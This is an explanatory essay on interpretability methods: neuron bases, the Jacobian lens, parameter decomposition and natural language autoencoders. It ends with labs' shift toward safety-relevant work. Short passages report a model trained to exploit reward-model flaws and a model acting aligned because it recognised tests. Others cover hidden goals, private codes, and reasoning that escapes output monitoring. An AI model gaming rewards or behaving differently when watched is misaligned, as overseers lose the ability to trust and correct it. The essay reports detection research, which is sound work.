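*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) followed the essay with experiments on another model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. In this mixture-of-experts model, a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs, called experts. Setting the weakest 92.2 per cent of the chosen experts' activations to zero raised prediction loss by only 2.9 per cent. The researchers also grouped each neuron's activations into *modes*, according to which earlier components drove the neuron and which later ones used its output. Most neurons had a single mode or one that far outweighed the others.

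AI agents then experimented on neurons and wrote descriptions of them. Given a description, a judge model predicted with 95 per cent accuracy whether a passage would activate the neuron, but the inactive passages were random text, so few of them resembled the active ones. In two harder tests, models used the descriptions to write texts that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of ten billion tokens, and to simulate the strong activations token by token. The simulated activations repaired 73 per cent of the repairable damage from removing a neuron.

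### Objections to the neuron results

The figure of 92.2 per cent comes from a single model, so inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, ran a similar test on 23 open models. With the same 2.9 per cent rise in loss allowed, the smallest Gemma 3 model had to keep 37.9 per cent of its neurons on each token and the largest 21.5 per cent. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so it needed about 286,000 per token, compared with 14,000 for the smallest.

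Goodfire's figure also leaves out a shared expert that processes every token. With that expert included, the model keeps about 18 per cent of its active neurons instead of 7.8 per cent. Ranking all the neurons together reduces the share to 12 per cent at the same loss. These results weaken the claim that neurons give a short explanation of each prediction. The individual neurons may still be readable, since a long explanation can consist of clear parts.

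On readability, inneratom-ai found that neurons in two mixture-of-experts models looked selective largely because the router had already sorted similar tokens together. Ordinary clustering of the same tokens had nearly the same effect. The test didn't include Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token.

The choice of texts also matters. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) points out that an explanation is most valuable when a model does something unexpected, and calls for tests on gibberish, jailbreaks and patterns that a model can learn only from its prompt. The post gives no counterexample, but the last category is important here because a model can learn who lives where in a new story only from its prompt.

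### What a neuron adds, and whether it is a variable

As with features, the texts that activate a neuron may reveal little about its effects. The *Jacobian lens*, or J-lens, which Anthropic introduced in 2026, reads the concepts in a vector at an intermediate layer as a list of tokens. It uses Jacobians, matrices that describe how small changes in one activation affect a later one. Averaging them over many token positions gives a single linear map $\bar J_\ell$ for layer $\ell$. In simplified form, the lens gives a vector $v$ the token scores

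$$W_U\,\bar J_\ell\, v,$$

where $W_U$ is the matrix that converts the final residual stream into token scores. Some positions produce very noisy Jacobians. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates – October 2026*, therefore fit a separate map to each cluster of activations and combine the maps with learned weights, which mostly discard the clusters that give poor readouts. Their version, the J++ lens, is better at revealing the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning.

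Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, applied the J-lens to the output vectors of neurons. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B responds to two subjects that look unrelated, the password cracker John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, but its output promotes "John" in both cases. An automated description of what activates the neuron doesn't mention John. In Shone and Dunlap's sample, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent of cases or fewer.

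The John neuron is readable, but it doesn't represent the variable "author of the Gospel". It supplies a name, and something else in the network must determine which question that name answers. Similarly, a neuron that promotes "Paris" could help answer a question about Alice in one text and about Bob in its twin. Alice's city would then be a pattern across neurons for different cities, and a list of neurons wouldn't show that these together represent one variable. A single neuron could still represent a variable that is a matter of degree, such as how positive a review is.

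A catalogue of neurons would also leave out the attention heads, which compare the marks that link an entity to its attribute.

The neurons of one network may not match those of another. The car neurons in Cammarata's image models split as the models grew, much as features split in larger dictionaries. Two analysts can avoid this problem only by studying the same trained network. Even then, they might group a neuron's activations into different modes or describe them differently, so some of their disagreement would be about how to interpret the units rather than what the units are.

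### Dividing up the weights

*Parameter decomposition*, which researchers at the safety organisation Apollo Research and at Goodfire have developed since 2025, is a method for splitting a network's weights into parts. One attraction is that the parts can be made to add up to the original network, whereas autoencoders leave an error, which reduced performance considerably in the case of GPT-4. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that the reduction was usually at least as large for the other leading autoencoders of the time.

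One version of parameter decomposition writes each weight matrix $W$ as a sum of parts $u_c v_c^\top$. Each part reads from one direction, $v_c$, and writes to another, $u_c$. A small additional network estimates how much part $c$ matters for the input $x$, as a number $g_c(x)$ between 0 and 1. The original network then runs with the weights

$$\tilde W(x) = \sum_c m_c\, u_c v_c^\top, \qquad m_c = g_c(x) + \big(1 - g_c(x)\big)\, r_c,$$

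where each $r_c$ is a random number between 0 and 1. A part with $g_c = 1$ keeps its full strength, and a part with $g_c = 0$ gets a random strength. Up to details, training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \Big\lVert W - \sum_c u_c v_c^\top \Big\rVert^2 + \beta_1\, D\big(f_{\tilde W}(x),\, f_W(x)\big) + \beta_2 \sum_c g_c(x)^p.$$

The first term makes the parts add up to the original weights. In the second, $D$ measures how much the output changes when the network uses $\tilde W$. The third term keeps the number of important parts small for each input. Random strengths are a stricter test than deletion, because a part that doesn't matter should make no difference at any strength.

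A matrix that copies two numbers shows how this can select one decomposition among many:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \frac12\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} + \frac12\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

On the input $(2, 0)$, the first decomposition needs only one of its parts, while the second needs both, since they produce $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$. If the two numbers are usually non-zero at different times, the third term of the loss is lower for the first decomposition. If both are always present and their strengths vary freely, each decomposition nearly always needs two parts, and the loss differs little between them. So parameter decomposition still has the identifiability problem. The parts add up exactly, but the choice among possible sums depends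 on which inputs occur together.

Early tests used toy networks with known mechanisms. In one, a network had to compress five sparse inputs into two dimensions and restore them, and the method recovered a separate part for each input. This is a fair test of the objective, but the true mechanisms of a language model are not known, so results there cannot be checked against them.

The parts of the weights are better suited to describing operations than values. Suppose one part helps the model retrieve a person's city. It could matter equally whether the answer is Paris or London, so it would be a single component for a step that dictionaries describe with a different feature for each city. The activation would still contain the city and the mark that links it to Alice. An analyst would need to decompose the weights to find the step and intervene on the activation to find the variable.

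### Descriptions in sentences

The J-lens can return "Alice", "Paris", "Bob" and "London" for an activation, but like a list of features, this list doesn't show who lives where. A sentence can include that information. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained language models at Anthropic to translate activations into sentences and back.

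A *natural language autoencoder* (NLA) consists of two models that start as copies of the model under study. The *activation verbalizer* receives an activation $h$ in place of one token in a fixed prompt and writes a description $z$ of up to about 500 tokens. The *activation reconstructor* sees only the description and tries to recover the activation. Together they minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert h - \text{AR}(z) \big\rVert^2, \qquad z \sim \text{AV}(\cdot \mid h),$$

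where AV is the verbalizer and AR the reconstructor. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, while the verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning and receives a higher reward for a description that leads to a smaller error. The NLAs for three Claude models explained between 60 and 80 per cent of the variance in the activations.

This loss doesn't require the descriptions to be true, or even readable. Before the main training, both models therefore learn from summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which had to imagine what a language model would be processing as it read a text. Without this preparation, some early runs produced garbled text even as the reconstruction kept improving. The reconstruction error therefore doesn't determine the description. The preparation and a penalty for drifting away from ordinary language make it readable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the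 summaries introduce unknown biases.

Two models trained together might also develop a private code within ordinary prose. When the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points or translated them into French, the reconstruction became only slightly worse. The reconstructor therefore seems to get most of its information from what the words mean.

### Whether the descriptions are faithful

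An analyst can test a description by editing it, passing the original and edited versions through the reconstructor, and adding the scaled difference between the two results to the model's activation. In one example, Claude Opus 4.6 ended a couplet about a carrot with "rabbit". When researchers replaced the rabbit theme in the description with a mouse theme, the model ended the couplet with "mouse" or "house" instead, but the edit worked only about half the time and some lines were odd.

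A second edit comes closer to changing a relation. The system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers. The user asked for an odd number, but the model usually gave an even one. Changing the description from "even is rewarded" to "even is penalized" produced many more odd answers than a random change to the activation did. The edited description still referred to even numbers and changed only whether they were rewarded or penalized. A stricter test of binding would swap Paris and London in a description of Alice and Bob and check whether the model then swapped their homes.

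Many specific claims in the descriptions are false. For example, the description produced from a text about Korean historical records mentioned a chronicle that does not appear in the text. Claims about the general theme were more reliable than claims about names or quotations. The share of false claims stayed about the same during training, even though the reconstruction improved.

The loss gives one reason why an NLA might get a relation wrong. Suppose that the activation has length one and that a record of Alice's city contributes a vector of length 0.15, pointing in perpendicular directions for Paris and London. If the description names the wrong city and the reconstructor adds the corresponding vector, the squared error grows by

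$$2 \times 0.15^2 = 0.045.$$

An NLA that explains 70 per cent of the variance leaves up to 30 per cent unexplained. The reward favours naming the right city, but it favours getting the theme right much more. Deleting a true claim from a real description harmed reconstruction more, on average, than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to use for checking individual claims.

Like any powerful probe, the verbalizer could also infer something from an activation that the original model never inferred, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use the descriptions as hypotheses to check by other means. When an early version of Opus 4.6 answered an English prompt in Russian, the descriptions referred to Russian long before the answer began. The researchers therefore looked for training examples with translated prompts and untranslated answers, and found them.

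Repeating the method raises problems that dictionaries don't have. The verbalizer samples its words at random, so a single trained NLA can describe the same activation in several ways. Paraphrases are harmless, like a change in the order of features, but somebody has to judge whether two sentences are paraphrases. The researchers put more trust in claims that recur at several neighbouring tokens, and these claims were true more often. But neighbouring activations contain much of the same information, and the same verbalizer may make the same error about each. Agreement between separately trained NLAs would be better evidence, especially if they had been prepared with different summaries.

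Despite these weaknesses, NLAs helped AI agents investigate a model that its developers had secretly trained to exploit known flaws in a reward model. Agents with an NLA could trace the model's behavior to this training without access to the training data, while sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help. An NLA just before the middle of the model produced descriptions that mentioned reward-model bias, but one about two-thirds of the way through didn't.

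### Why two laboratories changed their priorities

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had already moved away from complete reverse-engineering, a change Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025). They had spent much of 2024 improving the trade-off between reconstruction error and sparsity in autoencoders, and concluded that this had taught them little about whether autoencoders were useful. They learned more from tasks where they could compare autoencoders with other methods.

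One such task was to train a classifier on a few autoencoder features. The team had expected it to handle unfamiliar data better than an ordinary probe, but it mostly didn't. Autoencoders worked similarly poorly for removing knowledge from a model. In a study at Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misalignment in a set of tests, partly because it recognised them as tests. Subtracting a direction for this recognition raised the measured rate of misalignment to about 8 per cent. The best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and autoencoders didn't improve on it.

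Nanda and colleagues still consider autoencoders useful for discovering things that nobody thought to look for, such as a hidden goal. If a researcher already knows what to study, they recommend building a dataset for it. These comparisons show that a convenient list of features often isn't worth producing when a simple probe will do. They concern detection and control, so they don't show whether autoencoder features are the model's real parts.

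Anthropic's team followed a year later. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey wrote that the team had shifted from trying to decompose models fully to work that could help safety within 6 to 18 months. A complete account had proved difficult, and newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading their output is becoming a weaker safeguard. The company also needs to find out why its models have behaved badly in real incidents. Some of its monitors are already based on tools that translate activations into text, but the team doesn't consider these tools reliable enough to be the main defence.

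Nanda and colleagues argue for setting full decomposition aside, partly because they see a substantial chance that AI with human-level general abilities will arrive within two to five years. They see no sign that the approximation error of dictionaries will go away. Networks also compensate when researchers remove a component, which makes the results of interventions hard to interpret. Partial understanding has been enough for several useful applications. They don't want ambitious work to stop, but they would judge it by its results on practical tasks instead of by approximation error.

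Others think that this standard selects the wrong research. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that studying a model's internals takes extra work and then has to compete with methods that don't require it, so only research that beats the baseline survives, whether or not it explains anything. The same criticism applies to NLAs, because nobody can trace a description to the part of the activation that produced it. One reader added, in reply to DeepMind's post, that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted the uses of their theories. Another answered that most progress comes from modest improvements.

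Nanda and colleagues have a partial answer to the critics, since a practical task can test understanding. For example, a researcher might predict the smallest change to a prompt that will stop a model from deceiving its user, then try it. A decomposition that contained the model's variables should do well on such tests. But a steering vector may pass the same test without any decomposition, and each test covers only a behaviour that someone thought to examine. A full decomposition could also account for computations that nobody has thought to test, which is the best reason to keep looking for one.
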